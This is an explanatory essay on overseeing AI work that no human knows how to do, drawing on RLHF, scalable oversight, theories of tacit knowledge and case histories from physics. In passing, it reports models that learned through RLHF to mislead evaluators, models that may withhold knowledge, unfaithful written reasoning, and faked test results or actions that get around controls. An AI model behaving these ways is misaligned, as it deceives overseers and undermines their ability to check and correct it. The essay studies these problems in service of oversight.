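# Overseeing AI work in fields where no human has the know-how

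## What does it mean to oversee work that no human knows how to do?

Overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means judging its work well enough to decide whether to reward, accept, use or stop it. Until recently, the people judging the work could usually have done it themselves, only more slowly. AI systems now produce some proofs, designs and research that no living person could have produced and that few or no people can check. The problem belongs to AI safety, but part of it is older than computers. Patrons, editors and hospital governors have always had to rely on people with skills they lacked.

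### What oversight is for

People judge AI work for several purposes. During training, a developer needs judgments of the model's outputs so that training can make the good ones more likely. Once the model is in use, whoever asked for a piece of work has to decide whether to accept it, which could mean running a program, citing a theorem or synthesising a compound. A company or regulator also has to decide whether to release or withdraw a system, and that decision covers all the work the system will go on to do, most of which nobody has seen yet. A mistake in training affects more work than a mistake in accepting a single program, because a rater who rewards faulty programs helps to make a model that writes more of them.

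Some writers use the word "oversight" more broadly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a 2025 seminar on human oversight, treats it as one safety layer within a larger risk management system, because people watching a system cannot deal with every risk. Not knowing how to do the work harms an overseer's ability to judge it more than any other part of oversight.

The standard way of training on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters score or compare a model's answers. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their verdicts, and then adjusts the first model so that it produces answers with high predicted scores. Correctness enters the procedure only through the raters. The share of answers they approve is

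P(approved) = P(right) × P(approved | right) + P(wrong) × P(approved | wrong)

where P(approved | wrong) stands for the share of wrong answers that raters let through. Training pushes up the left-hand side, and it can do so either by making more answers right or by making the wrong ones more persuasive. Raters who can tell good work from bad keep P(approved | wrong) near zero and so close off the second route.

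*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment in which human evaluators approved more of a model's output after RLHF, though the output was not necessarily more correct. They also accepted a substantially larger share of the wrong answers. On a question-answering task, they marked more incorrect arguments as correct with complete confidence, and on a programming task, they made most of their additional errors with 75% confidence. When the researchers trained on a more accurate reward, correctness improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that flaws in the reward caused the problem. The models were weak by today's standards, but a flawed reward gives strong models the same incentive.

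Jan Leike (2023) graphed the general problem in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk given while Leike was a head of alignment research at OpenAI. In the graph, the difficulty of the tasks AI can do rises as AI improves, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably judge stays flat. Leike expected RLHF to start failing about where the two lines cross.

Scalable oversight is the usual name for methods meant to keep oversight reliable when the AI is more capable than its overseers. The term's focus has shifted from overseers' limited time to their limited ability. As Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) recall in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Dario Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human supervision. Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language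 Models*, used it for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, so the overseers need not be human.

### Three reasons why a person may be unable to check

Discussions of oversight often run together three situations that call for different remedies.

Sometimes a person could check the work but lacks the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that he barely looks at raw code any more. A competent engineer could still read any one of those files and judge it well, but nobody can read them all.

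Sometimes experts exist but the overseer is not one of them. The owner of a small firm who asks an AI agent for a contract under Japanese law cannot tell whether a clause is void, though a lawyer in Tokyo could. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists both speed and work outside the reviewer's expertise as reasons why supervision breaks down. Human institutions routinely face this difficulty, as Leike remarked of company managers. A member of Leike's audience who did not really understand physicists' claims about quantum gravity described coping by getting two of the physicists to argue with each other.

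Sometimes nobody has the know-how. In 2026 AI systems found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades, so overseers could not consult a human who knew how to find them. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects more of this. In an October 2025 talk, published as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, he argued that human intelligence stays roughly fixed while AI systems acquire better rules of thumb than any person has. His example was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. People can still check some work that nobody could have done, as when a laboratory measures the shape of a protein that no chemist could have predicted. This section is about work that nobody knows how to do and that has no such check. Hiring more reviewers makes up for a shortage of time, and hiring the right one makes up for an overseer's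 ignorance of Japanese law, but neither helps when no one has the skill.

People who write about scalable oversight often have in mind AI actions too subtle for any human to understand, but some researchers in the field think the shortage of time is the more important problem. They argue that a developer has to judge a vast number of actions and can spend only a little on each. A developer who spent a whole project's budget on a single suspicious action would almost certainly come to understand it, at least while AI systems are not much cleverer than people. The practical aim is therefore to get more accurate judgement out of each hour of human attention. Bodkin and colleagues reach a similar view from what is happening inside the labs, where they think the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds expert understanding. They propose comprehension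 audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to an independent auditor without AI help, and stop work on it if they cannot.

This is probably right about where most oversight fails today. But it assumes that more time leads to understanding, which is true only for someone who has, or can acquire, the relevant know-how. A programmer given a month with a strange piece of code will work out what it does. It is much less clear that a month would help someone judge a research strategy whose merits depend on a feel for the subject that no human has developed. The audits' rules exempt staff from explaining the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry as a whole understands, because nobody could. Delegating the oversight does not solve the problem either. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI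 Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that people may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight itself.

Evidence about overseeing work beyond all human expertise is also hard to get. Leike wanted test tasks that were real, too hard for people to judge unaided, and had a known answer, but pointed out that these requirements conflict, because a real task that no one can judge has no obvious source for the answer. Bowman and colleagues chose tasks at which human specialists succeed and unaided people fail, so that the specialists can mark the result. Leike recommended a design proposed by another researcher at the same workshop, which plants a subtle flaw in a real answer and tests whether overseers find it with and without AI help. Both designs are sensible, but neither quite measures oversight of work that no human knows how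 to do. The first tests how well help makes up for an overseer's lack of expertise when expertise exists, and the second tests whether overseers catch mistakes of a kind that somebody already knew how to make.

### Know-how and tacit knowledge

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the idea that doing a thing well differs from knowing facts about it its modern form. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about when to use the others would not solve the problem, since he would have to apply that one intelligently too. Ryle concluded that know-how is not a stock of facts, and later added that, unlike knowledge of a single fact, it comes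 in degrees. Some philosophers have since argued that know-how is factual knowledge after all. On the view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim, and to grasp this in a special practical manner. This dispute has limited bearing on oversight, because both sides have to accept that a pupil can hear the same fact from an instructor at the poolside, believe it, and still be unable to swim.

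Skilled people often cannot say what they are doing. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, called such knowledge tacit. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist keeps his balance with no idea, or a quite wrong idea, of how he does it, and most people can recognise a familiar face but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise it. Polanyi thought tacit knowledge could be studied to some extent, since an observer with a film camera may identify some of the movements in a skill. But a learner who has practised the separate movements still has to discover how to combine them, and no instruction does that for him. Medical students read about symptoms in textbooks and learn to recognise diseases at the bedside, under a teacher. The sociologist Harry Collins later studied the same kind of knowledge in physics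 laboratories. An AI system's skills are stored in billions of numerical settings rather than in written rules. If those skills include tacit knowledge, the system may give a true and clear explanation that leaves the overseer about as able to judge its work as before.

### What an overseer may want to know

How much know-how an overseer needs depends on what they want to find out. They may want to know whether a result is right, why it is right, or whether anything is wrong with it.

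Leike's case for optimism was that judging is usually easier than doing. The example was chess, where one can see who won without understanding the winner's strategy, because the rules fix the result. Judging the quality of the play requires more knowledge. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle held that a spectator who does not know chess sees every move as clearly as his neighbour but cannot tell clever play from stupid, because understanding a performance takes some competence in performances of that kind. He thought this competence could be fairly modest. "It does not take genius to recognise genius," he wrote, and a good drama critic may be a poor actor. Plenty of people have partial competence in most human skills, but when an AI system has a skill that nobody shares, even partial competence may be missing.

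Leike thought that academic research is also easier to judge than to do, but was less sure that anyone has a good way to tell good economic policy from bad. Economic policy has no clear test of success like checkmate in chess.

Checking whether anything is wrong is another task again. The final position of a game doesn't show whether the winner cheated, and a program may pass every test its user thought of and still contain a backdoor. Bodkin and colleagues list the forms this takes in AI research: incomplete work that looks finished, faked test results, and actions that get around a system's controls. Because the overseer has no list of what to look for, they need a sense of what normal work in the field looks like, which people mostly get by doing the work.

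The decisions described earlier depend on these kinds of knowledge to different degrees. Someone accepting a single result may need to know only that it is right. A decision about release also has to take into account work the system has not done yet, so it helps a great deal to know why past results were right and whether anything odd contributed to them.

### Three methods, and the use of history

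In debate, two AIs argue against each other before a judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. The evidence for debate is still mainly theoretical, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading developer using such protocols in production.

For a machine-checked proof, a person or an AI writes the argument in a computer language so that a program can verify every step. Nobody has to follow the argument, but somebody has to make sure that the formal statement means the same thing as the original question.

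Relying on tests means judging a system by its results, regardless of how it produced them, as people do with Go programs and weather forecasts. This works only where the outcomes become known in time to act on them and where the test cases resemble the ones that matter.

Each method rests on an assumption about know-how. Debate requires the better-informed party to put what it knows into arguments that the judge can follow. Machine-checked proof requires people to state exactly what they want, and testing requires that success on the cases tried carries over to the rest. Historians and sociologists have studied many episodes in which people could not put their know-how into words, competent scientists failed to repeat an experiment, or a craft died out although its products and some of its instructions survived. The outcome is now known in a number of these episodes, unlike in most current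 AI work, so they can be used to check the assumptions.

The comparison is limited because the experts in those episodes were human. Doubters could question them, send a student to work beside them for a year, or replace them with someone else who had the skill. People can question an AI system too, but someone then has to judge its answers as well. It is uncertain whether a person could learn by working beside it, as Polanyi's medical student learned at the bedside. Where no human has the skill, the only replacement is another AI.

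## Why is know-how hard to put into words?

Harry Collins made two detailed studies of physicists trying to do something another laboratory had already done. In both, the physicists who failed were competent, had suitable equipment and could read the published work. The studies also show what eventually helped them, which gives some idea of how much an AI could tell its overseers about work only the AI can do.

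### The TEA laser

A gas laser can produce more power when its gas is at higher pressure, but the electric current then tends to jump through the gas in a single arc instead of spreading evenly, as the laser requires. In 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory solved this problem by using pulses too short for an arc to form and sending them across the laser's axis instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. The result was the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. When the laboratory announced it in early 1970, after two years of official secrecy, nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half an atmosphere. The TEA laser was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

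*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how the technique for building TEA lasers reached Britain. In the summer of 1971, Collins found five university physics departments and two government laboratories in Britain that had built one or were building one. He interviewed members of all seven, and later members of the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique on, including the Canadian one, which he called Origin.

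Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and there was plenty to read. Most of the British groups first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. A fuller article appeared in *Applied Physics Letters* that June, and about thirteen papers citing it followed each quarter. Preprints and internal reports also circulated. One British group even made what seemed to be an exact copy of a successful laser, but could not get it to work or explain the failure, and gave up.

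Apart from Origin, the laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins counted twelve such links, four of which involved somebody going to work at the other laboratory for an extended period. Half of the twelve grew out of earlier exchanges about other equipment, and one came about because a physicist had been best man at the wedding of somebody in another department of the source laboratory. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from intermediaries who had all the details but had never built the laser.

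Even people who visited a laboratory with a working laser often failed to build their own, because the laser's builders did not fully understand it. One developer had four contradictory theories of how the device worked. Another laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that they had to be machined very precisely, which one group found impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

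Collins described another pitfall in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The laser had a large, heavy capacitor, which anyone working from a circuit diagram naturally stood on the bench. The lead to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance (its resistance to rapid changes in current) stopped the laser from working. People who had visited another laboratory built a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

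It is harder to say how much of this knowledge was impossible to write down. In the 2021 interview, Collins recalled that the journals contained very good information. But in his 1974 account, written closer to the events, he described early articles that served mainly to claim priority. A member of Origin told him that an article contains enough to prove you have done the thing, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". A later article was far more thorough, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. When Collins wrote, an American university group was trying to follow it, and had started by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances. Collins was careful not to rule out that a laboratory could succeed from published sources.

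### The quality factor of sapphire

Secrecy mattered less in the second case, at least once the two groups had begun to visit each other. The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how long it goes on ringing after someone strikes it. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, the size of the vibration after t seconds is

A(t) = A(0) × exp(−πft / Q)

so a higher Q means a slower decay. Physicists planning new gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, because these would add less noise to the signal.

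For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had got above about 5 × 10⁷. The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so by the formula the best Russian crystals would have taken about 37 minutes to fall to half their initial vibration, and the best Western ones less than five.

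To make the measurement, an experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating with an electric field and uses a laser to track how the vibration decays. Energy leaks away through the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air. Each leak lowers the reading, and hardly anything can raise it by accident. The Western figures could therefore have come from poor technique. But the Russians might also have had special crystals, and they did nothing to dispel that idea.

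In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it but never got a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. They still believed him, and he returned the next summer to work with them for 90 hours in a week. In mid-June 1999 they measured a Q of more than 10⁸. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, so the skill had clearly passed to him.

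The Glasgow group had learned mostly small things. They had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov halved the time and accepted a poorer vacuum, saving the best one for the final measurement. He hung the crystal on a very short thread, so the thread was less likely to vibrate in time with the crystal and drain its energy. He used fine Chinese silk instead of their steel piano wire. He greased the thread with pork fat, or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the group found by trial and error that only some people's skin produced suitable grease. Above all, the group's leader said, they learned patience. They used to accept a figure after getting it several times in a morning, but Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days.

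In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported matching the Russian results independently, with a tungsten wire, so personal contact was not the only possible route. Collins attributes only part of the 20-year delay to tacit knowledge. Researchers have found such knowledge in other fields, from veterinary surgery to nuclear weapons design, but the sapphire study is unusual in showing what the knowledge consisted of.

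### Five reasons why knowledge fails to pass

Collins listed five kinds of knowledge that scientists can learn from one another in person but not from a paper. One is concealed knowledge, which experts withhold on purpose or journals have no room to print. The laser builders rarely turned visitors away, but some showed only part of the apparatus and others answered questions without volunteering anything. One builder told Collins that he always gave "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

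Knowledge may also fail to pass because of what Collins calls mismatched salience. A difficult experiment has countless details that could matter, and the expert and the learner pay attention to different ones, so the expert doesn't think to mention a detail and the learner doesn't think to ask about it. The length of the thread was one such detail. The Glasgow group had chosen lengths like those in a full-scale detector. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues had a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a simplified diagram.

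People can convey other kinds of knowledge only by showing them, and Collins calls this knowledge ostensive. The same book mentioned that a film of pork fat was important but could not specify how much to use. Too much grease makes the crystal wobble, and too little makes the thread stick and slip. An experimenter in Glasgow judged the amount by looking at the band it left on the crystal, and said that "there's a feel for what's enough and what's too much".

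With unrecognised knowledge, neither the expert nor the learner knows that a detail matters. The laser's capacitor frame seems to be an example, since a visitor could copy it without either person having thought about the length of the lead. Such knowledge often becomes explicit as a science advances, and Collins could later explain the frame in two sentences.

Finally, some knowledge is inaccessible to the person who has it. People form acceptable sentences in their native language without knowing how, and children learn to do this by unconscious imitation. Collins saw no such knowledge pass between the Moscow and Glasgow groups, because they already shared a broad scientific language. He thought differences in this kind of knowledge show up only when very different scientific world views meet. People trying to follow methods that an AI has worked out for itself may encounter such differences.

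### Could an AI's know-how be tacit in these ways?

Collins later decided that he had been treating different kinds of tacit knowledge as one. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book on the subject, he divides it into relational, somatic and collective knowledge. Relational knowledge is tacit only because somebody is keeping a secret or hasn't realised what the other person needs to hear. Somatic knowledge is in the body, and collective knowledge belongs to a society. The summary of the book at Chicago Reference uses cycling as an example, where balancing is somatic, while riding in traffic also takes collective knowledge of how other road users behave. Collins thinks that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that nobody can spell out collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee". The three usually occur together and feel the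 same to the learner. He now thinks much of what the laser builders knew was relational.

An AI system can have know-how of the relational kind. Its training data contain many habits and rules of thumb that people used without ever spelling them out, and a model that has picked one up could often state it if asked. In some respects it is a better source than a rival laboratory, because it can answer many more questions and does not compete for research grants. It may still withhold things if its training has rewarded that. Mismatched salience is a more ordinary obstacle. An overseer who does not know that the length of a lead matters will not ask about it, and the AI may not mention it.

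Somatic knowledge is tacit because the skill lies in the performer's physical make-up, and the performer can use it without being able to describe it. The same can fairly be said of a skill in a model's numerical settings. By Collins's reasoning, somebody could in principle describe that skill, though a researcher studying the settings would be more likely to do so than the model itself, just as a physiologist can say more about balance than most cyclists can. The description might be of little use to an overseer, as the equations for a moving bicycle are to a beginner learning to ride. There is also less pressure to put AI skills into words than human ones, because a developer can spread them widely by copying the settings to other machines, and each copy has the whole skill.

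Collective knowledge is the most contentious kind. Collins argues that machines do not have knowledge at all, because they do not share people's social and intentional life. Whether or not it counts as knowledge, language models can now write fluent, idiomatic prose, which was a standard example of something only members of a community can do. They learned it from a written record of what communities do, so living in a society does not seem to be the only way to acquire the ability. But an AI that follows mathematicians' sense of which results are interesting may be no better than the mathematicians at saying what that sense consists of. Overseers who belong to the same community can at least recognise when the AI gets it wrong, but they could not do that with standards that AI systems had developed mainly by working with one another.

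### The proposal to write it down

Some researchers think that AI's implicit knowledge can and must be put into a form that people can inspect. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI learns from both explicit and implicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge, such as papers and documentation, gives people something to check an answer against. Implicit knowledge, such as how experts debug a program or weigh up a design, was never written down because doing so took more effort than it seemed to be worth. AI picks up both good and bad habits from implicit knowledge, and people can't check which it is using with current methods.

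Their remedy is the "knowledge object", a structured record with four parts: a claim or procedure, the evidence for it, its scope and limits, and a note of who has checked it. In their example, an AI coding assistant records the claim that a certain way of managing database connections causes trouble above 100 requests a second. A senior engineer, Alice, checks it against 12 reports of past incidents and endorses it. Six weeks later, her colleague Bob finds an exception and adds it to the record, where every later user can see it. Later users can then rely on these checks instead of each repeating them.

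Alice and Bob are invented, and Liu and colleagues report no experiment. The studies they cite are evidence of the problem. Specialised legal AI tools made things up in 17% to 34% of queries, and ranges that models gave with 99% confidence contained the right answer only 65% of the time. None of this shows that knowledge objects would help. Liu and colleagues say the test still to be run is whether AI systems make fewer errors when they draw on validated records than on unvalidated ones.

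The system Liu and colleagues propose has a more basic difficulty with work that no human knows how to do. They use "implicit knowledge" mainly for what people could have written down but did not, which is close to Collins's relational knowledge. A shared record is a sensible idea for that kind of knowledge. But they also cite research suggesting that reasoning patterns are spread across a model's network in ways that are hard to inspect, and making records easier to keep would not change that. Their system also depends on validators with practical experience, such as Alice, who can judge the claim about databases because she has run them. The sentence about pork fat in the Russian book was true and its writers had the experience to back it, but a reader still could not have learned from it how much to use.

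### Is know-how knowledge of facts?

So far the argument has followed Ryle's view. His best-known opponents, the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, argue in *Knowing How* (2001) that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. If they are right, it might seem that an AI could hand over its know-how by stating those facts.

Part of their case is linguistic. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form as "Mary knows where her piano is", and knowing where the piano is means knowing the answer to a question. By analogy, knowing how to play means knowing an answer to the question "How could I play?". *On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (Bzdak, 2008) quotes their analysis, which uses the term "practical mode of presentation" for grasping such an answer as someone who can act on it would.

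Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, adds the objection that the usual reasons for treating know-how as special apply equally to other kinds of knowledge. A baseball fielder catches a ball automatically, without reciting any facts, but he also knows automatically when to raise his glove. If being automatic shows that knowing how is not knowledge of facts, it shows the same about knowing when. Some opponents accept that conclusion. The philosopher Michael Devitt points to the desert ant, which wanders until it finds food and then heads straight home. People say that the ant knows where its nest is, but Devitt sees no need to credit it with knowledge of any fact.

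Critics have found the practical mode of presentation obscure, and some suspect that it is Ryle's know-how under another name. They also cite a case of amnesia, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. After brain surgery, a patient known as HM could form no new memories of facts, yet over ten trials he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. Defenders of the factual view reply that HM needed fresh verbal instructions before each trial, so his performance depended partly on facts.

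Even defenders of the factual view deny that it would make know-how possible to convey in words, which is the question that matters more to an overseer. In a later paper, *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson (2017) write that knowing how to swim, or where to move a racket to return a serve, cannot be explained without words like "this", "here" and "now", which depend on the situation. They conclude that "Not all propositional knowledge is discursive knowledge," meaning that a person can know a fact without being able to spell it out in general terms. Stanley's example in the encyclopedia is a punch-drunk boxer who acts out his moves and says, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." He has put a fact into words, but someone listening by telephone would learn nothing. Even someone watching may see only the part of his method that he uses on that occasion.

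According to Stanley, the French sentence *Pierre sait nager* means that Pierre can swim, while *Pierre sait comment nager* suggests that he has read a description of swimming and has probably never tried it. An AI's explanation may likewise give its overseer a description of the work without the ability to do it.

### Asking an AI to explain itself

An explanation is most useful where the missing knowledge is relational. An overseer can ask what the AI took for granted, which details would ruin the result if changed, and what a newcomer would probably get wrong. Such questions could have saved the laser builders much time, at least when the source laboratory knew the answer.

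Explanations are a poor guide to the quality of the work. Origin had a working laser and a developer with four contradictory theories about it, and the laboratory that insisted on precise electrodes seems to have given its advice in good faith. People can do excellent work and explain it badly, and the same may well be true of AI. Liu and colleagues cite direct evidence from 2023 studies that the reasoning a model writes out often does not reflect how it reached its answer. The models in those studies are old, and newer ones may do better. Still, an overseer without the know-how has no easy way to tell a faithful account from one that merely sounds right. The laser builders did not have to rely on the explanation, because a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. Disputed experiments offer no such sign, and scientists can get caught in the experimenter's regress, where they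 need the right result to know whether the experiment was done well.

An AI can easily supply a record of how hard the work was. Collins suggested that scientists publish this, for example by stating that a result took 17 months and about 165 runs the first time and now takes around seven runs. Scientists tend to leave such figures out because they look like weakness. If an AI system's logs included them, an overseer could see whether a success came after three attempts or three thousand.

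An overseer can also ask an AI for many specific predictions and check how often they are right, without understanding how it arrives at them. The Glasgow group came to believe the Russian results months before they had seen a high Q, partly because of Checkhov's care and partly because of his predictions. He would say that a certain change would make the reading worse, and when they made the change, it did. This fits Stanley and Williamson's account of skill as a disposition to know the right thing in each new situation. An expert who cannot state a general rule may still be able to say what will happen in each case. However, Checkhov's predictions could be tested within hours, while a prediction about the effects of an economic policy may take ten years to test, and the government has to decide before then.

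## What does a failed replication show?

When a second laboratory repeats an experiment and does not get the same result, either the original result was false or the second laboratory lacked the skill to reproduce it. In the sapphire case, Western groups failed for about 20 years to match the Moscow figures, which were right. People who oversee AI face the same uncertainty when a human laboratory tries to repeat an AI's finding and fails.

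Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the odds after a failure:

odds(false, after the failure) = odds(false, before) × P(failure | false) / P(failure | true)

Attempts to repeat a false result nearly always fail, so the top of the fraction is close to 1. If the result is true and the second team has a chance q of reproducing it, the bottom is 1 − q. A failure by a team with q = 0.9 therefore multiplies the odds that the result is false by about 10, while a failure by a team with q = 0.2 multiplies them by only about 1.25. Several failures are stronger evidence than one only if the teams fail for separate reasons. The Western groups all lacked much the same knowledge about threads and grease, so the later failures added little to the first. An overseer needs a rough estimate of q, but Harry Collins argued that scientists in a disputed field have no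 independent way to estimate it.

### Weber's gravitational waves

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that accelerating masses send out gravitational waves, which very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. In the 1960s Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, tried to detect them with a large aluminium bar hung in a vacuum. Crystals on the bar turned its vibrations into an electrical signal. Such a bar always vibrates a little, so the recordings contained many peaks that gravitational waves hadn't caused. Weber later compared two bars at different sites and counted the peaks that occurred at the same moment. He also repeated the count with one recording delayed, so that any matches were due to chance. A higher count without the delay would suggest that something was shaking both bars.

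Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a summary of Collins's account, reports that Weber claimed in 1969 to have detected about seven peaks of gravitational radiation a day. Many physicists were sceptical, because a universe producing that much radiation would soon burn itself up. Six other groups built detectors, and none found gravitational waves.

Collins, who began his fieldwork among these physicists in 1972, denied that the six failures could settle the question on their own. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth. But a good detector is one that gives the correct output, and nobody knows the correct output until they know whether the waves are there. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, traces this circle, known as the experimenter's regress, to the tacit knowledge in experimental work. Nobody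 can fully specify the skill involved, so the only reliable sign that an experimenter has it is getting the correct result.

The builders of the TEA laser avoided the regress because a working laser was unmistakable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* quotes Collins as calling the laser's power a "universally agreed criterion of experimental quality". If a group's laser did nothing, the group knew it had made a mistake. But when a gravitational-wave detector registered nothing, it might have been badly built, or it might have worked and had nothing to detect.

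Weber criticised all six experiments, and physicists who did not believe him criticised five of them. The detectors differed in the material of the bar, the electronics and the statistical methods, and a defender of Weber could blame any of these differences for a failure. If bars tuned to another frequency detected nothing, he could even treat the failure as a discovery, since it might mean that the waves came only at Weber's frequency.

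When Collins asked physicists how they judged one another's work, they mentioned things like the prestige of a university, the size of a laboratory and the experimenters' nationality. He inferred that they had no scientific criterion that could decide the matter. Feiten points out that this doesn't follow, because people may use poor reasons even when good ones are available.

By about 1975, almost everyone except Weber and his supporters considered the dispute over. Collins gives much of the credit to the physicist Richard Garwin, who published the first unambiguous statement against Weber while other groups were still hedging. Someone in Garwin's group told Collins that an ordinary paper saying they had looked and found nothing "would have just sunk without trace".

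### Did calibration settle the matter?

Allan Franklin, a philosopher and historian of physics, thinks the physicists rejected Weber's claims for good scientific reasons. He and Slobodan Perovic set out those reasons in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998). One of the main reasons was calibration, checking an instrument on cases whose answer is already known. Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them, which in effect measured their own q. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis.

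Weber replied that real waves might come in longer pulses than people expected, which his method was better at finding. The critics then ran their own data through his method, searched for long pulses as well, and still found nothing. The groups also exchanged data and programs so they could check each other's work. The critics found serious mistakes in Weber's. A programming error had created false coincidences, and he had reported coincidences between two detectors using recordings made four hours apart.

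Collins replies that calibration works only if people accept the artificial signal as a fair substitute for the real one. An electric pulse pushes on one end of the bar, while a gravitational wave acts on all of it. Because of this difference, one researcher tried to calibrate his detector with the gravity of a small rotating bar. Collins thinks Weber could have defended his case for longer if he had refused to accept the electric pulses as a test. Collins also says that Franklin misread him, since he never claimed that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication was impossible.

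Franklin and Collins later wrote a chapter together, *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* (2016). By then they regarded their remaining differences as a normal disagreement between historians. They still disagreed about method and about what some of the physicists had intended, but no longer about deep principles of knowledge.

Franklin has the better case on whether the outcome was reasonable. If each of the six groups had an even chance of detecting real waves, and they failed independently, their failures would multiply the odds against Weber by about 64. A defender could reject this conclusion only by supposing that all six had the same weakness, which the calibration tests made hard to believe. Collins showed that Weber could have gone on arguing, but each new excuse would have made his position less probable.

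Collins's point about substitutes is more troubling for people who oversee AI than for physicists. Franklin considers the Weber case atypical because in most physics experiments nobody doubts that the calibration signal is adequate. Physicists could also reason about how a bar responds to a push. Someone who has checked an AI's work on a thousand problems with known answers has no comparable theory of how the AI will behave on a problem that no human can solve.

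### Planted signals

Later gravitational-wave physicists tested themselves as well as their instruments. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has detectors in Washington state and Louisiana, which bounce laser light along arms four kilometres long. It works with a similar detector in Italy called Virgo. The teams let a few members secretly nudge the mirrors to imitate a passing wave. The analysts did not know whether or when this would happen. LIGO's *DARM recon* describes these planted signals, or blind injections, as a test of "the human parts of the detection process".

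Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, two LIGO physicists, explain the reasoning behind the fake signals in Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*. Some colleagues badly wanted a discovery, and others doubted that the detectors were sensitive enough to make one. The possibility of a fake gave the enthusiasts a reason to be cautious, and the sceptics had to treat every candidate as a signal they might be expected to find. The team also wanted to agree on a standard of proof before reputations depended on it.

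To judge a candidate, the analysts used a more thorough version of Weber's delay. They shifted one site's recording against another's by more time than a wave could take to travel between the sites, so any coincidences had to be accidental. They did this many times to estimate how often noise would produce a coincidence as strong as the candidate.

In 2007 the organisers planted a short burst in the data, which one search program detected and another missed. The analysts calculated that noise would produce a similar signal about once in 43 years. After allowing for the number of different searches they had run, they put the chance of such a false alarm at around 10%. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) reports that they neither confirmed the signal nor ruled it out.

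Another signal planted that year imitated two stars spiralling together, but earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the Louisiana site at the time. A data-quality rule removed that period from the main search, according to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010). The analysts had planned to search the removed data for strong signals, but they learned the details of the planted signal before doing so. They later judged that they would probably have pursued it, which is weaker evidence than if they had pursued it before learning those details.

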